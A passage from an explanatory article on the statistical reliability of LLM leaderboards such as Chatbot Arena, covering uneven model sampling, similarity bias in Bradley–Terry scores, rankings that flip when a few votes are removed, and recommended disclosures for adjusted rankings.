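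Arena also showed some models more often than others. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. As long as voters and prompts stay the same, this uneven sampling mainly makes some scores more precise than others.

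The prompts on a leaderboard site change over time, and models leave. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 of 243 public models that had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The paper also simulates four models on a site where the prompts shift from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because the site had tested that model mostly on the old task. Labeling users by ability can't fix this, but comparing models on votes from the same period or the same mix of tasks can.

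### Near-copies

The Bradley–Terry formula is also inaccurate for models that closely resemble each other. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, a lead of 105 points. Their results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* measures this by adding a multiplier to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,(\theta_A - \theta_B).$$

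It sets $k$ to 1 for unrelated models and estimates 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a $k$ of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. A likely explanation is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently. The estimate for versions falls to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win for each side.

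Correcting for sorting bias barely changes the overall ranking, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The largest change is 8 points. The bias matters more to a company deciding whether its new version beats the old one, and to anyone who adjusts a ranking by comparing two related models through a third. The paper's simulations suggest that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points, while votes against other models would leave an error of 2.5 points no matter how many the company collected.

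### When a few votes decide the order

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Their program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes, and fits the ranking again. Deleting two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes they examined was enough to change the top model. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place.

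This is less serious than it sounds, because the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied and the margins of error already gave reason to doubt their order. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) applied a stricter standard that required the overtaking model to lead by more than the margins of error. Meeting this standard took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

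The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the winner, and they suggest that expert judges and better questions probably explain this. If so, the result supports relying on skilled voters. However, MT-bench also compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would make any ranking harder to change, whoever voted.

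Adjusting for ability can make a ranking more fragile, because some votes then count for much more than others. In the reversal example, the weights reduce A's 1,000 votes to an effective 360, by a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. An analyst should run the deletion test on the adjusted ranking as well as the original.

### What to publish with an adjusted ranking

Readers can judge an adjustment only if the site publishes enough about it:

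- The target population, including the mix of prompts and the weight on each pair of models. The site should choose these before seeing the results.
- The original and adjusted rankings side by side, as *What Wins a Vote?* recommends, with margins of error for both.
- How and when the site measured ability, whether it means skill at the task or at judging answers, and how often the labels are wrong.
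- The number of votes for each ability group, pair of models and month, and the effective number after weighting.
- The chance of drawing each pair, the dates when models joined and left, and the number of private variants each company tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* goes further and asks Arena to publish every private score and limit companies to, for example, three variants at a time.
- The results of the four checks, including any that the adjustment failed or the site couldn't run.
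- How strong a missing trait would have to be, and how few votes it would take, to reverse the main result. A curve like Yang and Chen's is better than a single figure when the answer depends on something nobody can observe.

A site can publish most of this without releasing anyone's conversations. Even Scale AI, which keeps Showdown's votes private, could publish a table of how often each group of users judged each pair of models, so outsiders could check for sorting.
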